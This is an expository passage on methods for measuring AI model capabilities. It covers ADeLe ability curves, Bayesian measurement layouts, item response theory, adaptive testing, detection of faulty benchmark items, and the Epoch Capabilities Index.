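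Zhou and colleagues' compromise is the *dominant slice*. For each level $l$ of the chosen demand, they keep the questions that have level $l$ on that demand and no more than $l$ on any other. For example, of three ADeLe questions with level 2 for identifying relevant information, they keep one about a population because none of its demands is above level 2. Another, about a Baron Todd, has level 3 for attention and for everyday knowledge, and the third, a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man, has level 5 for applied sciences. They exclude both because a model could easily fail them on those other demands. The natural-science slice keeps just under a quarter of ADeLe's questions.

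The next step is to compute the success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve, the *subject characteristic curve*:

$$p(l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(l-a)}}$$

Here $p(l)$ is the chance of success at level $l$, $a$ is the level at which that chance is 50%, and $k$ is the steepness of the curve. When the curve is steep, the model goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing within a level or two, so the demand level predicts its results well. The flatter the curve, the less accurate those predictions are.

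The table shows an invented model on two tests, which differ only in the number of level-5 questions.

| Level | Success rate | Correct, first test | Correct, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 18 of 100 | 90 of 500 |
| **Average** | | **61%** | **40%** |

A curve with $a = 4$ and $k = 1.5$ passes almost exactly through these success rates, so the model's ability is 4. The additional hard questions lower the average by 21 points but do not change the ability. The fit gives equal weight to all levels with at least 100 questions, and proportionally less weight to levels with fewer.

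This model has an ability of 4, which means it gets half of the level-4 questions wrong. Somebody who needs 95% reliability should give it nothing above level 2.

### Abilities above level 5

Strong models often have a success rate above 50% at every level that ADeLe covers. If a model's success rate is 90% at every level from 2 to 5, the curve through those points is flat and never reaches 50%. Zhou and colleagues therefore add an artificial point, or anchor, with zero success at level 20. This anchor has as much weight in the fit as all the real levels together.

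The anchor doesn't affect the ability of the model in the table, because its curve is practically at zero well before level 20. But it largely determines the ability of the model that gets 90% at every level. A least-squares fit to levels 2 to 5 gives that model an ability of about 9.4 with the anchor at level 20, and about 6.6 with the anchor at level 10, although its answers are the same. By ADeLe's rule of thumb, one person in $10^{19}$ could answer a question at level 20, so it is reasonable to assume the model would fail there, but it would be just as reasonable to assume this at level 12. An ability above 5 shows that a model did well on the hardest questions available, but the difference between a 6 and an 8 depends heavily on where the anchor is.

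For the weakest models, the abilities published by Zhou and colleagues are not the levels at which the models succeed half the time. Zhou and colleagues compute ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which equals the 50% level for a curve that starts near 100%. But if a weak model's curve starts at 40% and has a steepness of 0.5, its 50% level is −0.8, which is meaningless on a scale that starts at zero. The area gives an ability of 1.0 instead, but the model succeeds only 29% of the time at level 1.

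### What else can shift the estimate

The dominant slice for an ability removes questions with a higher demand on another ability, but keeps those with an equal one. A question with level 4 for both logical and quantitative reasoning therefore belongs to both slices. If nearly all the level-4 logic questions also involve level-4 arithmetic, a model that handles very hard logic but only moderate arithmetic will fail them, and its logic ability will come out too low. A collection with purer logic questions would give a higher figure. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the slices depend on how demands correlate in the collection, and that this can make the estimates less accurate. The measured ability thus depends on which demands the questions combine, though not on which other models took the test or, in the simple case above, on how often each kind of question appears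 at a given level.

Some difficulty levels also have few questions. Only 13 questions are rated 5+ for modelling other minds, and if a model gets about half of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from roughly 23% to 77%. So few questions have little weight in the fit, so the lower levels and the anchor largely determine the curve. To check whether they needed all the questions, Zhou and colleagues removed most of those with near-identical demand profiles. This left 6,179 questions, and the 15 models' measured abilities hardly changed. The smaller set takes less computation to run, but it comes from the same benchmarks and has the same gaps.

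Guessing can raise a model's measured ability. If every question in the table had four options and the model guessed whenever it did not know the answer, its success at level 4 would be 63% instead of 50%, and its measured ability would be about 4.5. The curves don't correct for this, even though every question has an unguessability score.

Task formats can have the opposite effect on weaker models. Two of the oldest models in the study, OpenAI's Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, were not trained to follow instructions and often repeat a question instead of answering it. This counts as a failure on whatever the question demands. If the model in the table left a random half of the questions unanswered, its success rates would halve and its measured ability would drop from 4 to about 2.5, even with the same knowledge. Some psychometric models include an "inattention" parameter, which lets the curve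 start below 100%. Without this parameter, a low measured ability may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it does not recognize what the task requires.

### The profiles of 15 models

An *ability profile* is the list of a model's abilities on all 18 rubrics. Zhou and colleagues produced profiles for 15 models. The table gives each model's overall success rate on ADeLe, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

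| Family | Share of questions correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Babbage-002 10%, Davinci-002 16%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 41%, GPT-4o 71%, o1-mini 77%, o1 84% |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 1B 22%, 3B 38%, 11B 46%, 90B 65%, 405B 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B 35%, 7B 56%, 14B 70%, 32B 75% |

The DeepSeek models and the two o1 models are *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek made its four models by training small Qwen models on the output of its much larger R1, a technique called distillation.

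Knowledge abilities mostly increase with model size and are lower in the small and distilled models. Reasoning models are better at logical and quantitative reasoning, learning and abstraction, and identifying relevant information. They are also better at modelling other minds, which Zhou and colleagues found surprising. Even the 7B distilled model shows some of these gains, but the small distilled models do poorly at spatial reasoning, perhaps because it requires both a large model and reasoning training.

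These are comparisons between existing models, not experiments. The study has no ordinary Qwen models to compare with the distilled ones, so some of their difference from Llama may come from Qwen itself. The reasoning models could also write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per answer, while the others could write only 2,000, although Zhou and colleagues did ask the others to reason step by step. The finding about other minds is the least certain because it rests on only about 300 questions.

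In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, abilities barely rise between the second-largest model and the largest. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that increasing model size brings diminishing returns, and they argue that abilities show this more clearly than average scores, which level off anyway as they approach 100%. However, the two Llama models differ in more than size, because the 90B model belongs to a later release (3.2) than the 405B model (3.1).

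None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, so the profiles are a poor guide to current systems. In its 2026 overview, the ADeLe Team reports that GPT-5 also improves on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no ability scores for it.

### Measurement layouts

Slicing looks at one demand at a time. The alternative is to estimate all the abilities together, using a model of how they combine to produce success. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) calls such a model a *measurement layout*. Experts decide which features of a task matter, which abilities they call on, and what formula connects them. The Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible values for each ability and gives more weight to values that make the observed successes and failures likely. This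 produces an estimate of each ability with a measure of its uncertainty.

Their first test used the results of 68 entrants to the animal-arena contest, on 69 reward-finding tasks each. The layout has two abilities, navigation and vision, along with a preference for turning left or right and a term for unexplained noise. Leaving out the last two, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\text{navigation} - \text{distance}) \times \sigma(\text{vision} - \text{smallness})$$

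where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. In the full layout, a reward behind the agent also makes navigation harder. An agent that reaches big distant rewards but misses small nearby ones must have good navigation and poor vision. Neither task alone would show this, and the authors call the inference triangulation.

The agent Juohmaru succeeded in 54% of the tasks, and its estimated navigation ability was 2.50 on a scale up to 5.3. The standard deviation was large, at 1.08, because there were only 69 tasks. Sparklemotion, the unpredictable agent in the first section, succeeded in 36% and had a navigation ability of only 0.40. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes Sparklemotion as the more accurate of the two, which conflicts with these success rates. When Burden and colleagues held out a fifth of the tasks, the layout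 predicted results better than each agent's average did, mainly for agents with success rates between 20% and 70%.

Nobody knows the true abilities of real agents, so the researchers also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on tests of *object permanence*, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. A second team had to work out the agents' abilities from the results. They described about 75% of the agents correctly and did especially well with those that had a single weakness.

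The layouts' failures are more informative than their successes. Some agents had no object permanence but used a trick, such as going to where the reward was last visible, and the layout wrongly indicated that they had the ability. Another agent understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups. The layout had no feature for cups, and the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, so the second team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and was bad at platforms. A layout can only identify causes that its designers included, and experts must design a new one for each new kind of task.

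A layout can still expose problems that don't show up in a ranking. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Melting Pot, a contest meant to test cooperation between AI agents. Some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities than higher-scoring ones, and the top entries tended to do well in situations that did not require cooperation. The winning entry used fixed rules written for particular environments.

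### Whether a strength can offset a weakness

Two abilities are *compensating* if one can make up for a lack of the other. For example, someone can recognise a friend by face or by voice, so good hearing helps when the light is bad. Two abilities are *non-compensating* if the task needs both. An agent that cannot see the reward gains nothing from being good at navigation, so Burden and colleagues multiply the chances of seeing the reward and navigating successfully. If these are 30% and 90%, the agent's estimated chance of success is 27%, whereas averaging them would give 60%.

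Anyone comparing an ability profile with a demand profile faces the same choice. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model is two levels short on the second ability and three levels above what the task needs on the third. Zhou and colleagues predict failure, which assumes that the surplus does not make up for the shortfall.

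In the supplement, they tried a more flexible formula. For each of the 18 demands, it takes $\sigma(\text{ability} - \text{demand})$, adds the chance of guessing correctly as a nineteenth value, and combines them with a generalised mean:

$$S = \left(\frac{1}{19}\sum_{i=1}^{19} q_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

where $q_i$ are the 19 values. With $r = 1$ this is the ordinary average, in which strengths offset weaknesses. As $r$ falls, low values matter more, and at $r = 0$ it becomes the geometric mean. The average AUROC across the 15 models was 0.741 for $r = 1$, 0.757 for $r = 0.25$ and 0.738 for $r = 0$. Zhou and colleagues conclude that low values deserve extra weight, but that concentrating on them too much makes the ranking worse.

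This is weak evidence about compensation, because the differences are small and the formula has problems. It includes all 18 abilities even if the task needs only two. Suppose a model is far above the demand on 17 of them (98% each) and far below on one (2%). Ignoring the guessing term, the ordinary average is 93% and even the geometric mean is 79%, whereas multiplying the chances gives about 1%. If a question's answer can't be guessed, the guessing term is zero, so with $r = 0$ the formula, taken literally, gives the model no chance of success on that question.

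Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, count only the abilities that a question requires. Each has a margin $m$, the model's ability minus the demand, and a setting $\tau$ controls how far strengths can compensate:

$$z = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\tau m_k}\right), \qquad P(\text{success}) = \sigma(z)$$

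$K$ is the number of abilities required, and $\alpha$ is a constant. When $\tau$ is close to 0, the formula averages the margins, and when $\tau$ is very large, only the lowest margin counts. For a question with margins of +2 and −2 and with $\alpha = 0$, the chance of success is 50% if the stronger ability fully compensates for the weaker one, 21% at $\tau = 1$, and 12% if only the lower margin counts.

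To choose $\tau$, they simulated 20 agents with known abilities and checked how well the method recovered them. They chose $\tau = 1$, at which estimates of the worst-recovered ability had a correlation of 0.76 with the true values. But they used the same $\tau$ to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the test shows which setting makes abilities easiest to estimate. As they acknowledge, it does not show how abilities combine in real tasks.

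### Newer profiles

Prunty and colleagues then used this layout to profile six Google and OpenAI models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano. Their August 2026 report appears to contain the newest profiles with published figures, although it does not cover the flagship models of late 2026. They wrote their own rubrics for 18 abilities and had two language models rate about 19,500 questions. The researchers dropped two abilities because the raters agreed too little on them, and merged the other 16 into eight because the demands for them were so strongly correlated.

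| Ability | Correct on questions that need it | Average estimated ability | Strongest correlation with another estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge) | 59% | 5.59 | 0.27 |
| Social cognition | 65% | 4.08 | 0.23 |
| Language | 59% | 4.02 | 0.40 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 59% | 3.70 | 0.33 |
| Episodic memory | 56% | 3.23 | 0.31 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 57% | 1.99 | 0.61 |
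| Instrumental reasoning (causes and uses of objects) | 57% | 1.22 | 0.66 |
| Object permanence | 46% | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The last column shows how strongly uncertainty about one ability is tied to uncertainty about another. A high value means the method does not distinguish the two abilities well.

All six models have similar profiles, with the highest scores in knowledge, language and social cognition and the lowest in planning and reasoning about objects. The stronger models are ahead mainly in planning and in handling information. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 for planning, while the next-best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached only 2.37. Scores for knowledge and language differed much less between models.

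The comparison between models is more convincing than the comparison between abilities. The models answered 59% of the questions that need semantic memory and 57% of those that need instrumental reasoning, yet the estimated abilities are more than four levels apart. This gap could be real, because most questions need several abilities and the layout tries to separate them. But the three lowest abilities are also the three that are hardest for the method to separate. Prunty and colleagues do not assume that level 4 on one rubric is as demanding as level 4 on another, so it is doubtful that the models are stronger in knowledge than in planning in any absolute sense. No question in the collection reaches level 5 on any of the eight abilities, so the estimate of 5.59 for semantic memory is above every level they tested, much like ADeLe's ability estimates above 5.

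Their simulations also showed a limit on what testers can learn from one model's results. Raising all of a model's abilities by one level and lowering the constant $\alpha$ by one leaves the predictions unchanged. When each simulated agent had its own constant, the method recovered the agents' relative strengths well, but its estimates of their overall level had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true level. Using one constant for all the agents raised this to 0.98. With this kind of layout, testers can tell from a single model's answers where it is comparatively strong, but to tell how strong it is overall, they need a constant that is shared with other models or fixed in advance.

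## Estimating difficulty from many models' answers

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model using only a table of the models' results, without rubrics or raters. The table has one row for each model and one column for each question, and each cell records whether the model answered correctly. Psychometricians developed the method for school and aptitude tests, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published its simplest version in 1960.

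Estimating abilities and difficulties together lets us compare models that answered different questions. Suppose models C and D each get half of their questions right, but most other models get C's questions wrong and D's right. The two averages are equal, but C is the stronger model, and IRT estimates by how much.

### From a table of answers to a scale

In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the model's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

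$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. The curve has the same S shape as the one Zhou and colleagues fit to ADeLe's demand levels, but the difficulty $b$ comes from the models' answers instead of a rubric.

Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, since a model with ability 101 still has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 100. The zero point is therefore a convention, and researchers choose it differently. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, place it at the average ability of the models they study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common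 sense.

If researchers knew the difficulties, finding an ability would be easy. A model that passes a question of difficulty 0 and fails one of difficulty 2 most probably has an ability of 1. At that ability, this pair of results has a 53% chance (0.73 × 0.73), compared with 44% at an ability of 0 or 2. In practice they know neither the abilities nor the difficulties, so the software alternates between them:

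1. Start from rough values, such as those that the success rates suggest.
2. Hold the difficulties fixed and find the most likely ability for each model.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the most likely difficulty for each question.
4. Move the scale back to the chosen zero point, and repeat until the numbers settle.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this procedure for a version of IRT with an additional parameter. Takayama and Shimizu warn that the estimates in their version can settle on a solution that is not the best one. Other researchers use Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values for each parameter.

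If every model answers every question, the Rasch estimates depend only on totals. Two models with the same number of correct answers get the same ability estimate, whichever questions they got right. Likewise, two questions solved by the same number of models get the same difficulty estimate. Models A and B from the first section both scored 70%, so they would get the same ability estimate. The Rasch model would also wrongly predict that B does better on easy questions than on hard ones.

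When every model has answered every question, a question's difficulty in a Rasch model depends only on how many models solved it, not on which ones. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 35 models on 2,000 hard mathematics questions. They report that 37% of the models solved each of two questions whose estimated difficulties were 0.60 and 0.78, and they attribute the gap to several strong models solving the first question and failing the second. The gap more likely comes from the 400 simulated models that they added to the data.

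### Discrimination and guessing

Two more parameters describe each question in greater detail:

$$P(\text{success}) = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the question's *discrimination*, or how steeply success rises with ability. The *guessing* parameter $c$ is the success rate of a model with almost no ability. The two-parameter model includes $a$ and sets $c$ to zero, and the three-parameter model includes both.

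| Question | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 0 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Hard, high discrimination | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Hard, four answer options | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 45% | 63% | 80% |

The question with high discrimination separates a model with ability 1 from one with ability 3 almost perfectly. On the question with four options, the weaker model succeeds nearly half the time. Guessing also means that $b$ is no longer the ability at which a model succeeds half the time.

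With these parameters, a model's estimated ability depends on which questions it gets right. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compare two models that both answered 83.3% of WinoGrande correctly. One did better on the harder questions, and its estimated ability was 1.2, compared with 0.6 for the other.

With more parameters, different combinations of values can explain the same answers. When Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tried a four-parameter model in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, it placed questions that no AI model had solved in the middle of the difficulty scale, so they went back to the Rasch model. Li, Xu and colleagues hid a fifth of their table and predicted the hidden cells. The AUROC was 0.913 for the Rasch model, 0.910 for the three-parameter model and 0.866 for the two-parameter model. A different starting assumption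 raised the two-parameter figure to about 0.90, so most of its deficit came from how the model was fitted rather than from its formula.

These figures are not comparable with the lower 0.84 that Zhou and colleagues obtained with demand profiles. Li, Xu and colleagues pooled models whose scores ranged from 13% to 95%, so knowing only which model was answering made many of the hidden cells easy to rank. Zhou and colleagues computed an AUROC for each model separately, which rules out this advantage.

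Discrimination also seems to be a less stable property of a question than difficulty. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and fitted each language's answers separately. On an index from 0 to 1, agreement between the languages was 0.54 for the order of the difficulties in the Rasch model and 0.19 for the order of the discriminations in the two-parameter model. Item response models with more parameters fitted the answers within one language better, but the Rasch model is the safer choice for a small or mixed set of data.

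### Shorter tests

A question tells testers little about a model that is almost certain to pass or fail it. In the two-parameter model, the *Fisher information* measures how much a question contributes to the estimate of ability:

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

With $a = 1$, a question that the model has an even chance of passing contributes 0.25 to the total information, and one that it passes 95% of the time contributes about 0.05. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred even-chance questions with $a = 1$ therefore give a standard error of 0.2, as do 25 with $a = 2$.

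tinyBenchmarks (Polo et al., 2024) was an early application of IRT to language models. It grouped similar questions, selected about 100 per benchmark and gave every model the same ones. It then used IRT to estimate each model's score on the full benchmark from its answers. But a fixed selection cannot suit both weak and strong models.

*Adaptive testing*, which educators have used for decades, chooses each question based on the previous answers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted a two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models, then used it to track six other models through their training. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability. On MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, this gave more valid and steadier results than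 choosing questions at random, with one-fiftieth as many questions.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared their method with tinyBenchmarks, using 100 questions for each. With their method, a model's measured ability fluctuated much less from one training checkpoint to the next, with an index of variation of 6.1, compared with 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks. Validity improved only slightly. When they used a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that targets the same skill, the average error was 8.7 places, compared with 9.8 for tinyBenchmarks.

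Li, Tang and colleagues stop the test once the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough, instead of after a set number of questions. They calibrated their questions on more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, their program used an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the questions by an average of 0.157, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. With 100 random questions, the average difference was 0.240.

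The program had stopped at a standard error of 0.1. If that figure had been accurate, the average error would have been about 0.08, so the formula overstated the test's precision roughly twofold, possibly because HellaSwag measures more than one ability. When the researchers converted the abilities into benchmark scores, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, versus 2.4 for the random questions and 1.9 for 97 questions from tinyBenchmarks. The benefit of adaptive testing here was a shorter test rather than a more accurate score.

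*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same rule for choosing questions to safety benchmarks. All these methods aim to measure overall ability with few questions. But once the difficulty of each question has been estimated, the same formula can also predict a model's results on the questions it was not given.

### Finding faulty questions

A Rasch model assigns a very high difficulty to a question with a wrong answer key, because capable models are marked wrong on it. The fit then predicts that other capable models will fail the question too, although they will probably give the correct answer. Land and Bikel found that these questions can be distinguished from hard ones because agreement with the answer key falls as ability increases, whereas on a hard question it rises.

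Their formula has a fourth parameter, $d$, for the success rate of an extremely able model:

$$P(\text{success}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

They fit each question twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and flag it if the $d = 0$ curve explains the answers better. Among 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, answered by 114 models, they flagged 874. One is about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer marked as better states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors came from older benchmarks such as GSM8K and were carried unnoticed into newer ones.

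Among the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had a wrong answer key, excluding questions with no single best answer. A simpler method, ranking questions by how often the ten best models disagreed with the key, gave 91.5%, so most of the signal does not require IRT.

Both percentages depend on labels from GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgments of several strong models. If strong models make the same error on a question, the method will flag a correct answer key and the labels will wrongly support the flag. The flagged questions are therefore a good list for a human expert to check, but nobody should delete them automatically.

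Difficulty alone would be a much worse signal that a question's answer key is wrong. Kordi and colleagues checked the hardest tenth of GSM8K by hand and found wrong answer keys for five questions, less than 4% of those they checked.

The audit also found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model that rates other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong answer keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it too closely to them, but the answers cannot show which.

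### Questions that no model has answered

IRT estimates each question's difficulty separately, from the models' answers to that question. Plain IRT therefore can't predict anything about a question that no model has answered, such as a user's next task.

The oldest remedy is the *linear logistic test model*, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer introduced in the 1970s. It keeps the Rasch formula but builds the difficulty from features of the question:

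$$b_j = \eta_0 + \sum_k q_{jk}\,\eta_k$$

Here $q_{jk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in question $j$, and $\eta_k$ is how much difficulty each unit of that feature adds. Suppose arithmetic problems start at a difficulty of −1, each operation adds 0.6 and each carried digit adds 0.4. A new problem with three operations and two carries has a difficulty of 1.6, and a model with ability 1 has a 35% chance of solving it. ADeLe's demand levels could serve as the features. The weakness of this formula is that it gives two questions with the same features the same difficulty, even if one contains a trap that none of the features describes.

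In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing features by hand by having a language model convert each question into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its text. A second program learns to predict the question's Rasch difficulty from the embedding. The expensive part, collecting answers from many models, then happens only once.

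How well this works seems to depend on the material. Li, Xu and colleagues tried it on their mathematics questions, and every version had a typical error of more than one unit of difficulty. An error of one unit turns a true 73% chance of a correct answer into a forecast of 50% or 88%. So they instead predicted which of two questions on the same topic was harder, with an AUROC of 0.72.

A single difficulty also forces every model to find the same questions hard. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, drop this assumption in a model from August 2026:

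$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i + u_i \cdot \phi(e_j)\big)$$

The function $\phi$ reduces the question's embedding $e_j$ to a few numbers. The vector $u_i$ gives how much each number raises or lowers model $i$'s chance of answering correctly, and $\alpha_i$ is the model's baseline. The easier of two questions for one model can therefore be the harder one for another, which the Rasch formula does not allow.

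They tested this on 11 scenarios (groups of questions) from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. They checked how well the forecasts ranked the models on each new question, and how well the forecasts ranked the questions for each model, which is what a user needs to know when deciding whether to delegate a task.

| | New questions from the same scenario | Questions from another scenario |
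|---|---|---|
| Ranking models on one question | Strong; better than the Rasch version of Truong and colleagues | Varies, sometimes fairly strong |
| Ranking questions for one model | Strong; competitive with the other methods in most scenarios | Mostly close to guessing |

Rankings of models carry over more easily than rankings of questions by their difficulty for a single model, which hardly carry over at all. Model rankings probably carry over more easily because a model that is strong on one kind of question is often strong on others.

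Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of the AUROCs, not the average, so their good results within a scenario overstate how well the forecasts work for a typical question or model. Their bad results are more convincing, because a 90th percentile close to 0.5 means the forecasts are almost useless for the great majority of models.

The embeddings seem to capture what makes one question in a scenario harder than another, but nothing general about difficulty. A much simpler method, a separate logistic regression on the embeddings for each model, sometimes ranked models just as well, so the new formula's advantage over ordinary prediction from text is modest.

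### Whether the scale depends on the models

Zhou and colleagues object to IRT because its abilities and scales depend on which models are in the table. An IRT difficulty describes how hard a question was for those models, so adding or removing models can change every estimate.

This dependence has an advantage, since different questions are hard for models and for people, and a rubric based on human intuition would miss the difference. Kordi and colleagues compared IRT difficulties with school grades, expert ratings, question lengths and numbers of reasoning steps, and most of the correlations were weak. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, though their MATH questions all came from its hardest level. A third-grade question about pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest tenth for models, and Llama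 3 70B got it wrong.

Two studies seem to answer the objection. Kordi and colleagues had results from 4,354 to 5,870 models for each of their six main datasets. When they refitted the Rasch model on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the models, the rank correlation with the original difficulties was at least 0.998. Li, Xu and colleagues added two weak models to their 35, and then five models of mixed strength. Both times the rank correlation rounded to 1.00.

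These results suggest that random error is small, but they do not test the situation the objection describes. A quarter of 4,354 models is still more than a thousand, drawn from the same population. If half of all the models solve a question, the share in a random thousand will be between about 47% and 53%, so the order of the questions could hardly change. Adding five models to 35 leaves seven-eighths of the table unchanged. In practice, new models are stronger than the old ones, and developers may have trained them differently.

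Rank correlations also don't measure how far apart the difficulties are. Suppose three questions have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 in one fit and 0, 1 and 4 in another. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. But a model with ability 2 has a 50% chance of answering the last question correctly under the first fit and a 12% chance under the second.

Changing the scale's zero point doesn't affect predictions, but it can confuse anyone comparing reports. If three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1 on a scale whose zero is the average ability, adding a model with an ability of 4 raises the average to 1. The old models' abilities then become −2, −1 and 0, and every difficulty also falls by 1. The predictions stay the same, but the old models appear to have got worse.

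A more serious problem arises when newer models differ in which questions are hard for them. If a new kind of training makes long calculations easy but leaves obscure facts as hard as before, shifting the scale cannot make the old difficulties fit the new results. Li, Tang and colleagues found a mild effect of this kind when they calibrated one benchmark on models from before May 2024 and tested later ones. The average error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, compared with only 0.091 for a family of models left out of the calibration. Kordi and colleagues found that two newer Qwen models not used in the fit still did worse on each harder group of questions. The old difficulties therefore remain largely useful for newer models, at least over a year or two.

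A more basic problem is that a small set of models gives imprecise estimates of difficulty. In a Rasch model, the standard error of a task's estimated difficulty is at least $2/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ independent AI models, and it is that low only if all their abilities are close to the task's difficulty.

| Models | Smallest standard error | Range for a forecast of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.60 | 24% to 76% |
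| 35 | 0.34 | 34% to 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 47% to 53% |

The last column shows, with 95% confidence, how far the true chance could be from the forecast because of this error alone. A difficulty ranking based on 35 models may therefore be quite inaccurate even if adding five more barely changes it.

Related models add to the problem because they tend to fail on the same questions. Ten copies of one model would fill ten rows of data but provide hardly more information than one copy. Similarly, Takayama and Shimizu note that asking one model a question repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add a new test-taker. Land and Bikel excluded models whose answers were too similar to another model's. When Li, Xu and colleagues estimated difficulty using only the 11 Qwen models, the correlation with human ratings of difficulty fell from 0.34 to 0.28. They attribute the drop to the small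 number of models, but the similarity between the models could equally be the cause.

A table also gives very little information about the difficulty of questions that every model passes or every model fails, because any sufficiently low or high difficulty fits such results. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 questions, 8% of their total, because all the text-generating models gave the same answer. As models improve, more old questions end up in this group.

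Researchers can fix part of the scale to compare results over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, first fits ten *anchor* benchmarks that many models have taken. It then keeps their values fixed while adding the others, so a new benchmark with few results cannot distort the scale. Anchors work only while they still distinguish between models, so researchers have to add new ones before the old ones become too easy.

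Zhou and colleagues are therefore right about what the numbers mean, but their objection is weaker as an argument against using them. IRT's dependence on the set of models does little harm to predictions of how models similar to those in the table will do on known questions. An absolute statement, such as how much reasoning a model can manage, requires tying the scale to something outside the table.

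### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of this approach in AI applies it to whole benchmarks instead of questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Its table has a column for each benchmark, and the cells contain average scores:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the steepness of the curve, which corresponds to discrimination. The original fit used 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 model-benchmark pairs had a score. The fit can still compare two models with no benchmark in common through other models that share benchmarks with both.

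GPT-5 was estimated to have a capability of 2.65, and GPT-4o 1.77. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3, GPT-5 would score 88% and GPT-4o would score 33%. The published index uses different units. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places all other models relative to these two.

The index is useful for tracking progress over years as new benchmarks replace old ones, but it predicts only average scores on benchmarks, not results on particular tasks. The index also describes each model with one number, and its prediction errors show where this fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Several Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

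*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity, such as the time people need for a task, but that this also makes its numbers harder to interpret. Outside researchers therefore tend to compare rankings. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents, fits a Rasch model to individual tasks and checks only whether its ranking of models is similar to Epoch's, because the two use different benchmarks. The rankings broadly agree.

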